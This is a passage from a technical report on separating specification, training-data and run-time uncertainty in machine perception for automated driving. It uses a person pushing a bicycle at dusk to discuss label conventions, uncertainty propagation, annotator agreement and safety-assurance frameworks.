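# Separating specification, training-data and run-time uncertainty in machine perception systems

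## From an intended concept to a run-time estimate

A machine perception system turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into statements about its surroundings, for instance that a pedestrian is crossing the road twelve metres ahead. In an automated vehicle, planning software uses these statements to decide when to steer or brake. Developers build most such systems by supervised learning. They record scenes, people called annotators attach the correct answer, or label, to each recording, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the labels.

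Doubt can enter a machine perception system at three stages. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what the intended concept covers. Training-data uncertainty comes from the choice, coverage and labelling of the training and test data. Run-time uncertainty is doubt about the system's estimate for a particular input during operation. All three contribute to perceptual uncertainty, which is the doubt that remains about the true state of the world given everything known about the system and its output. Czarnecki and Salay (2018) traced how this doubt arises and passes between stages in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. A person pushing a bicycle across a road at dusk is a good test case because the scene is common and creates doubt at every stage.

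### What counts as a pedestrian

Someone first has to decide what the system should recognise. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither the occupant of a vehicle nor a rider, which makes the person with the bicycle a pedestrian. FAME's *Pedestrian* (2025), an entry in a vocabulary for automated mobility that follows an ISO document, leads to the same answer because it covers anyone travelling on foot, while FAME's *Bicyclist* (2025) covers only a person who rides. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines a pedestrian in *s4auto:TrafficParticipant_pedestrian* as a "human being not using a mechanical device for their trip". Under this definition the answer is less clear, because a bicycle is a mechanical device and the person may have ridden it to the kerb.

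Datasets also draw the line between walking and riding differently. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) has annotators label people who push a bicycle, or stand beside it with both legs on one side, as persons rather than riders. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a set of street images from Gothenburg, treats pushing the same way but counts anyone mounting a bicycle as a cyclist. Cityscapes also classes wheelchair users as riders, which a firm that wants its braking system to respond to "persons" may not expect.

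Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that rules can only partly specify a human category such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. A rule can give a sufficient condition. For example, a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition, and a person whose legs are behind a bicycle frame may not either. A rule can also give a necessary condition, such as being under eight feet tall, but many other objects meet it too. Examples are needed to decide the cases that meet the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones.

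For this reason Salay and Czarnecki want developers to reserve machine learning for requirements they cannot fully specify. Engineers can program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" directly, and that would be enough to stop short of the person with the bicycle. Classifying the person as a cyclist or a pedestrian matters more when the software has to predict where they will go next, since the two differ in speed, route choice and braking distance.

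### Recording and labelling the scenes

Developers then collect scenes that exemplify the concept, and how they select them determines whether the set includes a pushed bicycle at dusk. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes this selection for nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and for its offshoot nuImages. For about three quarters of the 93,000 labelled nuImages pictures, the team chose images on which an existing detector was uncertain, and favoured rare classes such as bicycles, as well as rain, snow and night. They drew the remaining quarter uniformly to keep the set representative. Selection by uncertainty can miss a detector's confident errors. If a detector confidently mistook every pushed bicycle for a ridden one, its confidence scores would give the team no reason to collect more pushed bicycles.

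Written instructions for annotators have to cover whatever the definition left open. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces Waymo's instructions for labeling pedestrians. The label for a person pushing a bicycle excludes the bicycle, but a person on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian, and the label includes the scooter. Rasch and Pai had annotators draw separate boxes for a pedestrian and the bicycle they were pushing, but a single "cyclist" box for a rider and bicycle.

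The annotation instructions for *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, contain no rule for a person on foot with a bicycle. They define pedestrians as people travelling on foot and use one box for a pedestrian and a stroller. An annotator who followed the stroller rule would draw one box around the person and the bicycle, while one who noticed the separate "bicycle" class would draw two. The table for edge cases is blank, and the same rules apply at night as during the day. The instructions are also inconsistent about unclear objects, which annotators should leave unlabelled according to one section and mark as "unsure" according to another.

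So the word "pedestrian" means different things in different datasets. A team that merged them would train one model on conflicting labels for the same kind of scene. Adding the LLVIP dataset would increase the conflict, because it includes cyclists in the pedestrian class, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025). Finer labels reduce the problem. With the attribute list in *CAR* (2021), annotators record whether a pedestrian is pushing or dragging something. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, lets annotators mark the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle. A developer can use such entries to count the pushed bicycles in a dataset, which the class name alone does not allow.

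Even under a clear rule, annotators disagree about objects they can barely see. Three annotators independently labelled 258 of Rasch and Pai's images. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.963 for large objects, 0.783 for small ones and 0.676 for small bicycles without a rider.

### Training, testing and use

Rasch and Pai trained three detectors on 80 per cent of their scenes, used 10 per cent for checks during development and held back 10 per cent for the final test. They split the data by scene rather than by image because near-identical frames of one person in both the training and the test set would have inflated the scores. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 0.726 out of a maximum of 1, and the weakest reached 0.580. This score combines finding the objects, naming them and placing the boxes accurately, all of which are judged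 against the labels. A detector that put the person and the bicycle in one box would therefore lose points under the MicroVision rule, though it might gain them under another.

In testing, the labels are the reference standard against which developers count errors, so faults in the labels affect the score. Fong and colleagues acknowledge one such effect in nuScenes, where annotators used laser or radar returns to label some objects that the cameras could not show. Detectors that use only cameras lose points for missing these objects.

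In operation, nobody labels the images. As the vehicle approaches the crossing at dusk, the trained model takes the camera image and computes a box and a probability for each class, such as 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.10 for neither. Some of that spread may come from the evening conditions. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025), a scheme for modelling how conditions in the world affect perception, has a comparable example, in which motion blur, headlight glare and low light may explain why a detector missed a car. The spread may also come from the training labels or the class definitions, and the three probabilities alone are not enough to tell these sources apart.

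### One triangle at three levels

Czarnecki and Salay gave the whole process a common structure in a seven-page position paper from a September 2018 workshop. The paper reports no experiments. Its basic figure, the perception triangle, has the concept at one corner, real-world situations at another and sensory data at the third. Semantics links the concept to the situations that are instances of it. A sensory channel links the situation to the data. Light from the person and the bicycle, for example, travels through the evening air to the camera chip. Perception algorithms then interpret the data, completing the path back to the concept.

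One instance of the triangle applies to the specification and covers all conceivable situations. At this level, developers state which facts the system must establish, from what distance, how quickly and with what maximum uncertainty. These requirements depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and light, in which the system is meant to work. For example, if the domain excludes dusk, the requirements don't cover it.

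No one can train a model on all conceivable situations, so development has its own version of the triangle, in which the situations are a finite set of recorded scenes and people interpret the data by labelling it. Operation has another version, in which the situations are whatever occurs on the road, the sensors are those of the vehicle in service, and the trained model interprets the data. Czarnecki and Salay assume that the model no longer learns at this point. Only the concept is supposed to stay the same throughout, and it reaches the model solely through the labelled examples.

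The triangle also fits a single scene. A pedestrian may be standing still while the perception algorithm produces several hypotheses, including that the pedestrian is walking slowly. Czarnecki and Salay describe perceptual uncertainty as a probability distribution over such states, where each probability expresses how credible a state is given what is known about the whole perception setup. They adopt the view from measurement science that true values cannot be known and that one should estimate the uncertainty. On this account, perceptual uncertainty is a different quantity from the score a model outputs. If the model outputs 0.95 for "cyclist" and its developers know that the training data contained no examples of people pushing bicycles, they have reason to be much less than 95% sure.

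In later slides of *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki treats a misperception as irrelevant to safety when the true and perceived states permit the same safe actions. By that test, mistaking the walking person for a cyclist does not matter if the vehicle had to stop in either case.

### The seven factors

Czarnecki and Salay place seven factors on the development and operation triangles. Below, this report sorts those factors and their proposed measures by the three stages instead.

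| Factor | Stage | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty: stakeholders can read the definition differently | Specification, with effects on development data | Expert review; statistics of disagreement between annotators, plus their feedback |
| Scenario coverage: how well the development scenes cover the concept and the operational design domain | Development data | Coverage and frequency counts from extra labels; field testing to find unforeseen situations |
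| Situation uncertainty: the scene itself hides part of the answer | Run time and development data | Distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter, with tests of their effect |
| Sensor properties: range, resolution, noise, placement | Run time and development data | Sensitivity studies with the trained model |
| Labelling uncertainty: annotators disagree or slip | Development data | Existing methods for combining answers from several annotators |
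| Model uncertainty: what the model has learned and how it will decide | Arises in development, appears at run time | Confidence measures, such as those of Bayesian deep learning |
| Operational domain uncertainty: scenes or sensors in use may not match those in training | Run time, by comparison with development data | Frequency of inputs that a novelty detector flags |

An unclear concept has two direct effects in their scheme. Developers who are unsure whether a person pushing a bicycle belongs under "pedestrian" do not know whether to collect such scenes, and annotators who come across one apply the class differently. Gaps in scenario coverage then raise model uncertainty and, through it, perceptual uncertainty. (The printed paper has "reduced" at this point, evidently a slip.)

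Situation uncertainty and sensor properties arise at run time, where they limit how much information about this person reaches the system on this evening. They also arise during development, because annotators work from recordings that have their own darkness, distance and camera noise. Czarnecki and Salay list these among the reasons annotators disagree, along with poor knowledge of the concept and plain mistakes.

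That makes conceptual uncertainty hard to measure, because the proposed measure is disagreement between annotators, and high disagreement could come from a vague definition or a dark image. Czarnecki and Salay ask for richer labelling, in which annotators also record features of the concept and the scene, such as occlusion and illumination. If annotators still disagree about pushed bicycles in bright pictures taken at close range, a developer can rule out darkness as the cause.

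Model uncertainty fits the three stages least well. It depends on the training data, but also on the type and capacity of the model and on the training procedure, so a model that is too small for the task can fail at run time because of a choice made in development, even where the definition and the data are sound. Faulty labels can also cause run-time failures that originate in development. *Perceptual Quality-based Model Training under Annotator Label Uncertainty* (2024) compares models trained with different labels on the same images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On rotated test images, a standard model trained with clean labels reached 44.6 per cent accuracy, and one trained with error-prone human labels reached 35.5 per cent. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero when all the probability falls on one class and grows as the probability spreads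 out, was 0.675 for the first model and 2.398 for the second. The second model's outputs alone would reveal high run-time uncertainty, but not that it came from the annotators.

Operational domain uncertainty overlaps with scenario coverage. If the operational design domain includes dusk but the recordings do not, the omission is a coverage gap in development and a mismatch in operation. A camera that slips out of alignment after a year on the road is only a mismatch, and better scene selection would not have prevented it.

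Czarnecki and Salay suggest a measure here based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. After training on the unlabelled development data, it rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the frequency of bad reconstructions indicates how often the vehicle meets something new. Such a method would probably miss a person pushing a bicycle, since a street with a person and a bicycle in it looks much like other streets. In his slides, Czarnecki judged that detecting unfamiliar inputs was still far from useful in practice.

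Czarnecki and Salay present the list as a first step. They leave three tasks to future work: systematically measuring the factors and their effects on perceptual uncertainty, finding methods to control the factors, and working out what kinds of argument and evidence a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) would need. They add that situation uncertainty, sensor properties, model uncertainty and operational domain uncertainty need to be assessed during operation as well as beforehand. The paper gives no rule for combining the seven measures or for dividing an observed error among them.

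### Aleatoric, epistemic, shifted, calibrated

Machine-learning research classifies uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic, a distinction that does not match the division into three stages. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if one knew the true relation between the available inputs and the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

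Czarnecki's slides include a common way of estimating the two at run time. The system produces several sets of class probabilities, p, for one image, for example by switching off random parts of the network each time. With H for entropy and E for the average over these runs,

total uncertainty = H(E[p])

aleatoric part = E[H(p)]

epistemic part = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)].

Suppose every run on the dusk image gives 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. The total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If instead half the runs give pedestrian with certainty and the other half give cyclist with certainty, the average and the total stay the same, but each run has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic.

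Neither result shows which stage the uncertainty comes from. An even split in every run could arise at run time, because the picture is too dark to show whether the person's feet are on the ground. It could also arise because annotators had no rule for pushed bicycles and labelled half of them as cyclists. That split looks like chance in the training data, but adding a sentence to the instructions and relabelling would remove it. Disagreement between runs may likewise come from missing dusk scenes or a badly chosen model. Both quantities can also be close to zero when the labels are consistently wrong. If every annotator had labelled pushed bicycles as cyclists, against the developers' intention, the runs could all agree on "cyclist".

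Aleatoric uncertainty can also change, because it depends on the system's inputs. A laser scanner or a few more video frames might resolve an ambiguity left by a single dark image.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was developed on and the inputs it receives in use. Czarnecki's slides call operational domain uncertainty "domain shift". Shift appears at run time but is defined relative to the development data, so images taken at dusk are a shift for a system trained on daylight but not for one trained on evening traffic. The specification can also change. If a firm decides that people pushing bicycles now count as cyclists, the correct label for the same image can change.

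A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of detections with a stated probability of 0.8 should be correct. (Czarnecki and Salay use "calibration" to mean the adjustment of sensors.) Judging which detections were correct requires a reference standard, usually labels. A system can therefore be well calibrated against labels that treat pushed bicycles as cyclists and still be wrong, with high confidence, about the concept its developers intended. Calibration is also an average over many inputs. Pushed bicycles at dusk may be so rare in a test set that even bad miscalibration on them would not visibly change the overall figure.

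### Cause and responsibility

Finding the cause of an error means working out what would have had to be different for the estimate to be right. For example, we can ask whether the system would have recognised the person with a different label, a few hundred more dusk scenes in its training data, or a better camera. Responsibility concerns who had the duty and the means to prevent the error or keep it from doing harm. A firm can be responsible for letting its vehicle drive at dusk, even though nobody is to blame for the low light.

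The work behind the nuScenes labels was divided between a labelling company and a research team. Scale, the labelling company, writes that its part included deciding on the taxonomy, developing the instructions for labellers and managing quality assurance. Fong and colleagues describe "multiple rounds of undocumented quality assurance" at the company, after which their own team checked the class of every tracked object.

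Suppose a pushed bicycle is labelled wrongly in a dataset made this way, and a model trained on it later misjudges a person pushing one at dusk. The annotator's label is one cause of the error. If the instructions had no rule for pushed bicycles, the omission by whoever wrote them is another. The dataset's owner accepted the labels, and a different firm may have put the resulting model into a vehicle. Each of them had some chance of catching the fault, and if the quality checks were not documented, an investigator will struggle to establish who checked what.

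## Whether the stages can be separated in theory

Measurement scientists use a standard rule, the law of propagation of uncertainty, to combine several uncertainties about one result. The rule is in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM (2023) still lists it as part of the Guide.

To apply it, an engineer writes the result as a function of everything that affects it and expresses the doubt about each source as a standard deviation. Some of these figures come from the statistics of repeated readings, others from a data sheet or from experience, and the rule treats both kinds alike. The combined uncertainty u follows from

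u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

Here uᵢ is the standard deviation for source i, cᵢ is how strongly the result responds to that source, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between sources i and j. The second sum counts each pair once and is zero if the sources are independent.

### Adding up doubt about a distance

Some of the doubt can come from the wording of the task. The length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre depends on its temperature, so anyone who asks for that length without naming a temperature is asking for a range of lengths. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), the Guide's companion dictionary, defines definitional uncertainty as the component "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", where the measurand is the quantity to be measured. Definitional uncertainty is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring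 that quantity, and any change in the detail of the definition changes it. Specification uncertainty is the same idea applied to a perception system.

The Guide's own calculations usually leave this component out. In the introduction to a late draft of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2006), the JCGM explains that the Guide treats definitional uncertainty as negligible, so that the measurand has essentially one value. That is reasonable for the length of a steel bar at a stated temperature, but much less so for the distance to a person pushing a bicycle.

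Suppose a requirement asks for "the distance to the pedestrian" and leaves open whether that means the nearest foot, the chest or the front wheel of the bicycle. If every point in a band 0.70 m deep is equally admissible, the standard deviation is 0.70/√12, or 0.20 m. Suppose also that the labels contribute 0.10 m, because annotators place the boxes by eye, and that the model adds 0.15 m at run time. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. An error of one metre at any stage moves the distance by one metre, so every c is 1. If the sources are independent,

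u = √(0.20² + 0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.27 m.

Perfect labels and a perfect model would still leave 0.20 m.

The two errors are probably not independent, though, because the model learns from the labels. If annotators tend to place people in dark clothing too close to the car, the model may learn this bias and exaggerate it, so that both errors put those people too close. With a correlation of 0.5, the second sum adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 to u², and the total rises to about 0.30 m.

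A test against labels with the same bias would not reveal the increase. The estimate's error is the sum of the definition, label and run-time errors, and the test label's error is the sum of the first two. Subtracting the label from the estimate leaves only the run-time error, so the test result is 0.15 m whether the correlation is zero or 0.5. Random slips in the test labels, by contrast, don't cancel, so they make the model look worse than it is.

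A separate reference can reveal the shared part of the errors. The firm could survey a few hundred scenes with a laser, measuring the distance to the point that annotators were told to mark. In this example, the labels differ from the survey by 0.10 m, the estimates differ from the labels by 0.15 m, and the estimates differ from the survey by about 0.22 m. If the first two errors were independent, the last figure would be 0.18 m, so the developer can solve for their correlation and get 0.5. The survey does not reduce the 0.20 m from the definition, because measuring the distance to a point cannot establish whether it is the right point to measure.

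This works because distance is a quantity, so errors in it can be measured in metres. When an annotator picks "cyclist" instead of "pedestrian", the error has no such size, so the calculation for class labels has to use probabilities, and the sources of uncertainty are then harder to separate.

### Sources that change category

The statisticians Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that many sources of uncertainty are neither clearly aleatoric nor clearly epistemic. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the answer Y for a given input x, written Var(Y|x), and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Under this definition, how uncertainty is classified depends on which variables are in the data. Uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is purely aleatoric for someone with no further information, but none of it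 would be aleatoric for someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation.

Omitted variables have this effect in ordinary datasets. Let Z be something that affects the answer but that nobody recorded. The variance then has two parts:

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z)] + E[(E[Y|x,Z] − E[Y|x])²]

The first part is the spread that would remain if Z were known. The second is the squared error from using one average answer for every value of Z. A developer who has no record of Z will count both parts as aleatoric. Once Z is in the data, the second part becomes epistemic, even though the street and the image have not changed. Gruber and colleagues mention missing radar and laser readings and the annotator's identity as examples of Z.

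Labelling errors cause a different difficulty, because random mistakes can produce a systematic error. Suppose that 90 per cent of figures with a certain appearance really are pedestrians, and that annotators pick the wrong class at random 10 per cent of the time. The share of "pedestrian" labels is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model trained on a million such labels will predict a probability near 0.82, and a million more will not move it towards 0.90. This bias is absent only when the two classes are equally likely to begin with. Gruber and colleagues count it as model uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty, although a larger sample does not reduce it.

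Gruber and colleagues use the same point to argue that a flexible neural network does not by itself let developers ignore model uncertainty. The common view is that if a network can represent any relation, developers only need enough data, but they argue that this assumes every relevant variable is present and recorded without error. A flexible network trained on the labels above would reproduce the 0.82 very accurately.

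The way people produce the data can change too. In occupation coding, experts assign standard codes to survey respondents' descriptions of their jobs. Gruber and colleagues cite a comparison in which experts from different institutes agreed on 57 per cent of cases, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71 or 84 per cent, depending on the institute. Experts pick up unwritten rules from their colleagues, so a model trained on one institute's codes does not transfer to another. Similarly, if a car firm changed its labelling contractor, similar images could be labelled differently even though the streets, cameras and written definition stayed the same. When the model's outputs then disagreed with the new labels, the firm might suspect a change on the road.

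The expected squared error of a prediction is exactly the sum of three terms: (1) Var(Y|x), the variance of the true answer Y for a given input x, (2) the variance of the prediction across possible training sets, and (3) the squared bias of the prediction. Gruber and colleagues link the first term to aleatoric uncertainty, the second to limited data and the third to the choice of model. But computing the terms requires the true average answer for each input, which nobody has for real images. Researchers have to approximate the aleatoric term first, and any error in it carries over to the others.

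These objections are weaker against a division by stage. If annotators follow different conventions, the uncertainty arises during labelling, whether or not anyone records who the annotators are. Survey statisticians have long used the total survey error framework, which sorts errors by the step of data production at which they arise. Gruber and colleagues recommend it for finding sources of error that a purely mathematical treatment misses. The framework helps locate errors, but it doesn't show how large each one is. A developer still has only images and labels, and quite different histories can produce the same labels.

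### One split with two explanations

In a large set of similar images of people pushing bicycles, 70 per cent of the labels might be "pedestrian" and 30 per cent "cyclist". This could happen because the definition was unclear, and 70 per cent of the annotators consistently read it one way and 30 per cent the other. It could also happen if every annotator agrees that these people are pedestrians but clicks the wrong button 30 per cent of the time. The uncertainty comes from the specification in the first case and from labelling in the second.

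| Observation | Two conventions, applied consistently | One convention, 30% random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "pedestrian" labels | 70% | 70% |
| Probability a well-trained model would give | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between two different annotators | 58% | 58% |
| Agreement of annotators with their own earlier labels | 100% | 58% |

With one anonymous label per image, the developer sees only the first row. The model's output doesn't help, because the model has learned the same 0.70 either way. An estimate of posterior risk, the error to expect on an input given the training data, doesn't help either. Adding a second annotator also doesn't help, because two people drawn at random from the first group agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two people who slip independently agree equally often.

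Asking the same person again does distinguish the cases. Consistent annotators always repeat their answer, while annotators who slip at random repeat it only when they are right twice or wrong twice, which again has a probability of 0.58. This difference is so large that fifty repeated labels would be plenty to tell the two pure cases apart.

The formula for omitted variables gives the same result in another form. In both cases the variance of the label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Let Z be the annotator's identity. In the first case, knowing who labelled the image removes all the variance, so the whole 0.21 falls into the second part of the formula. In the second case, identity makes no difference, so the 0.21 stays in the first part. A developer who records annotators' identities may therefore not need repeat labels of the same image. It can be enough for each person to label many images of pushed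 bicycles, if the images are similar enough to count as repeats.

Real labels will probably contain both effects, and two measurements can separate them. Let p be the share of annotators who follow the "pedestrian" convention and s the rate at which everyone slips. Then

share of "pedestrian" labels = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

self-agreement = (1 − s)² + s²

If the share is 70 per cent and self-agreement is 82 per cent, the second equation gives a slip rate of 10 per cent, taking the root below one half. The first equation then gives p = 0.75, so 25 per cent of the annotators follow the other convention, although 30 per cent of the labels are "cyclist".

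This solution depends on the strong assumptions that both groups slip at the same rate and that a slip the first time does not make a slip the second time more likely. The second assumption fails if annotators remember their earlier answers. Suppose there is only one convention, with 30 per cent slips, but half the time annotators recognise the image and repeat their earlier answer. Self-agreement rises from 58 to 79 per cent. The equations would then give a slip rate of about 12 per cent and place about 24 per cent of annotators in a second group that does not exist. Spacing the two sessions weeks apart would reduce this error, but an annotator who always misreads dark images would still look like someone with a convention.

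Perfect self-agreement does not prove that the definition was unclear either. The 30 per cent may all have misread a clear instruction in the same way, and their labels would look exactly like those of people who had chosen a defensible reading of a vague one. To find out which happened, someone has to read the instructions and ask the annotators why they answered as they did. The next section looks at how much annotators disagree in practice, both with themselves and with each other.

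The two cases need different fixes. If the errors are random slips, a majority vote among three annotators raises the share of correct labels from 70 to 78 per cent, and a vote among five raises it to 84 per cent. But if annotators are following two different conventions, a vote only selects the more common one, regardless of which the firm intended. Gruber and colleagues also object that keeping only the majority label discards information about how uncertain the annotators were.

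### How safety engineers divide the same doubt

Safety engineers have drawn the boundaries between types of uncertainty with repairs in mind. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020), of the car-parts supplier Bosch, classify uncertainty by what the developers' model of the world contains. Aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty is the randomness that a probabilistic model represents. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap that the developers know about, such as a probability estimated from few observations. They add ontological uncertainty for relevant things that are missing from the model without anyone knowing it. In their example, a model of a universe with two planets works well until a third planet, which nobody had included, disturbs the orbits.

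Uncertainty about a pushed bicycle can move through all of these categories. It is ontological while nobody on the team has thought of the case. When a test driver reports one and the team realises that it has no examples, the uncertainty becomes epistemic. After the team has collected thousands of examples and found that a stable 2 per cent look just like riders, the remaining uncertainty is aleatory for that model. The categories therefore describe how much the developers know at a given time, not the stage at which the uncertainty entered. Ontological uncertainty, for example, can come from a class missing from the specification or a kind of scene missing from the dataset.

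Gansch and Adee show how their categories might enter a safety analysis, using a small Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The object in front of the camera is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something unknown with probability 0.1. The classifier reports "none" for 4.5 per cent of cars and pedestrians and for 70 per cent of unknown objects. By Bayes' rule, a report of "none" then means an unknown object with a probability of about 63 per cent. (Their figures for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but even if the missing tenth belonged under "none", the result would rise only to 66 per cent.)

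The network can therefore assign an output to a likely source, but only because the developers set the probability of things they had not thought of at 0.1, and they have no good way to measure that number. If they had set it at 0.02 and scaled up the other probabilities, the probability of an unknown object given the same report would be only 24 per cent.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) arranges the sources of uncertainty as a causal chain. Causes such as an incomplete specification, poor training data or distribution shift produce an insufficiency in the trained model. The insufficiency stays hidden until a particular input triggers it and the output is wrong. A later check, for example against radar, may still catch the error. If nothing does, the system fails. The chain suits errors that pass through several stages, because one account can include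 a vague definition, an unbalanced dataset and a dark evening.

Following the chain backwards is harder. Burton's example table for a pedestrian detector gives "lack of generalization" two different causes, under-specification and distribution shift. The table lists a balanced training set as the remedy for the first and a run-time detector of unfamiliar inputs as the remedy for the second. A developer who knows only that the model generalises badly doesn't yet know which remedy to build. Burton accepts that engineers still have to establish these causal links through judgement and statistical studies. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, go further and argue that statistical association is not enough without a causal understanding of the system and its environment.

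Burton also gives a condition for calling a system acceptably safe:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

Here A stands for assumptions about the operating conditions, G for guarantees the output must meet, and AC for the lowest acceptable probability of meeting them. Developers set A and G in the specification. They estimate the probability of meeting G from a sample of recorded scenes, and the model has to meet G on each new input at run time. Each stage corresponds to a different part of the condition, but a test produces only one failure rate. If the sample contains no pedestrians with bicycles, or if G leaves open whether they count as pedestrians, developers cannot detect the problem from that rate alone.

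Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, come closer to dividing uncertainty by stage. Their general scheme separates uncertainty in the environment, in observations and in the technical system. They adapt this to machine learning as uncertainty about the input space and task, the data, and the model. All of these contribute to assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument for the system's safety holds. The comparison below applies the schemes to the person with the bicycle.

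| Doubt | Stage | Gansch and Adee | Burton and Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has thought of pushed bicycles | Specification | Ontological | Input space and task |
| The team knows it has few examples at dusk | Development data | Epistemic | Data |
| Annotators slip at a known, stable rate | Development data | Aleatory | Data |
| The model is too small for the task | Arises in development, appears at run time | Epistemic | Model |
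| The image is too dark to show the person's feet | Run time | Aleatory | Observations, in the general scheme only |

In the last row, the machine-learning version of "data" covers the samples used for training and testing, so poor visibility on a particular evening has no obvious place. The boundary between specification and data is also less firm than it appears in the table. Burton and Herd describe the chosen datasets as an implicit specification, so the absence of pushed bicycles from a dataset is a gap in both the data and the specification.

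Burton and Herd, who do not expect to quantify every source of uncertainty, borrow a four-level scale from Dow (2012). Levels one and two concern randomness and statistical confidence, level three concerns whether the evidence is complete, and level four concerns whether anyone understands the structure that produces the evidence. The 0.15 m from the test against labels might have a narrow confidence interval and so do well on the first two levels. Whether the test scenes resemble the roads is a level-three question, and what counts as the distance to a pedestrian is a level-four question. Burton and Herd also place an incomplete understanding of "what constitutes a pedestrian" at level four, where only qualitative judgement is possible. One of their remedies is to avoid the question by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, much as Salay and Czarnecki had proposed.

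In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) use Burton and Herd's scheme to argue that engineers should also separate the uncertainty of operating in an open world from the uncertainty specific to AI. A hand-written braking program, like a learned one, needs a definition of the situations it must handle and relies on sensors that work badly at dusk, but it has no training labels. They acknowledge that open-world uncertainty adds to AI-specific uncertainty, since developers who do not know what their vehicles will meet cannot judge whether a dataset is representative. A firm can use the distinction to identify which problems would remain if it replaced the learned model with ordinary code, but not to determine how much each contributes to an error.

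### When a rough split is enough

All the workable separations change one thing and hold the rest fixed. If the same annotator labels the same image twice, any difference between the labels is a slip. Relabelling the same images under a clearer rule changes the specification. Adding a second sensor to the same scene changes the information available at run time. Without an intervention of this kind, or an assumption that takes its place, the developer knows the total uncertainty but not how much each stage contributes.

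Even complete control over every stage would not always determine a unique share of the errors for each. Suppose a system misclassifies 20 of 100 people with bicycles. A clearer labelling rule alone would reduce that to 14, a better camera alone to 12, and both together to 2. If the firm changes the rule first, the rule removes 6 errors and the camera removes 12. If it changes the camera first, the camera removes 8 and the rule removes 10. Four of the errors disappear only when the firm makes both changes, so how to divide those four between specification and run time is a matter of convention.

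The usual reply is that developers need the split to choose a repair, and that an approximate split is often enough. Gansch and Adee concede that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, but they keep the distinction because the remedies differ. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas ontological uncertainty requires a new study of the environment and an extension of the model. Gruber and colleagues doubt that uncertainty can be divided cleanly, but they cite experiments in which imperfect estimates still helped in choosing which examples to label next. Labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than choosing examples at random or by total uncertainty, and adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

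The reply holds when the order of the sources is clear and the measurements don't share an error. It would have failed with the annotators who remembered their answers, because the firm would have rewritten a rule that everyone already understood. It does hold in the distance example. With the correlation at 0.5, the total is 0.30 m, and halving the definitional part reduces it to 0.24 m, halving the run-time part to 0.25 m, and halving the label part to 0.27 m. If the errors are independent, the total is 0.27 m and the same changes reduce it to 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25 m. The definition remains the best place to start for any correlation below 0.875. Some labels may need correcting afterwards if they mark a different point, but a developer can decide to settle the definition first without knowing whether the total is 0.27 m or 0.30 m.

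## Repeated labelling as a measure of unclear concepts and faulty labels

To check how far they can trust a set of labels, developers have several people label the same images and calculate how often the labels match. Usually everyone works from the same instructions. Occasionally a second group works from different instructions, or one person labels the same image twice. A mismatch can mean that the concept is unclear, that a labeller made a mistake or that the image is unreadable, and some of these designs make it much easier than others to distinguish these causes.

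### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make labels look better than they are when one answer is rare. Suppose two annotators say whether each person in a set of street images is pushing a bicycle. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases. But if only one person in twenty is pushing a bicycle, two annotators who always answered "no" without looking would agree every time.

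Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form that Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) give in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*,

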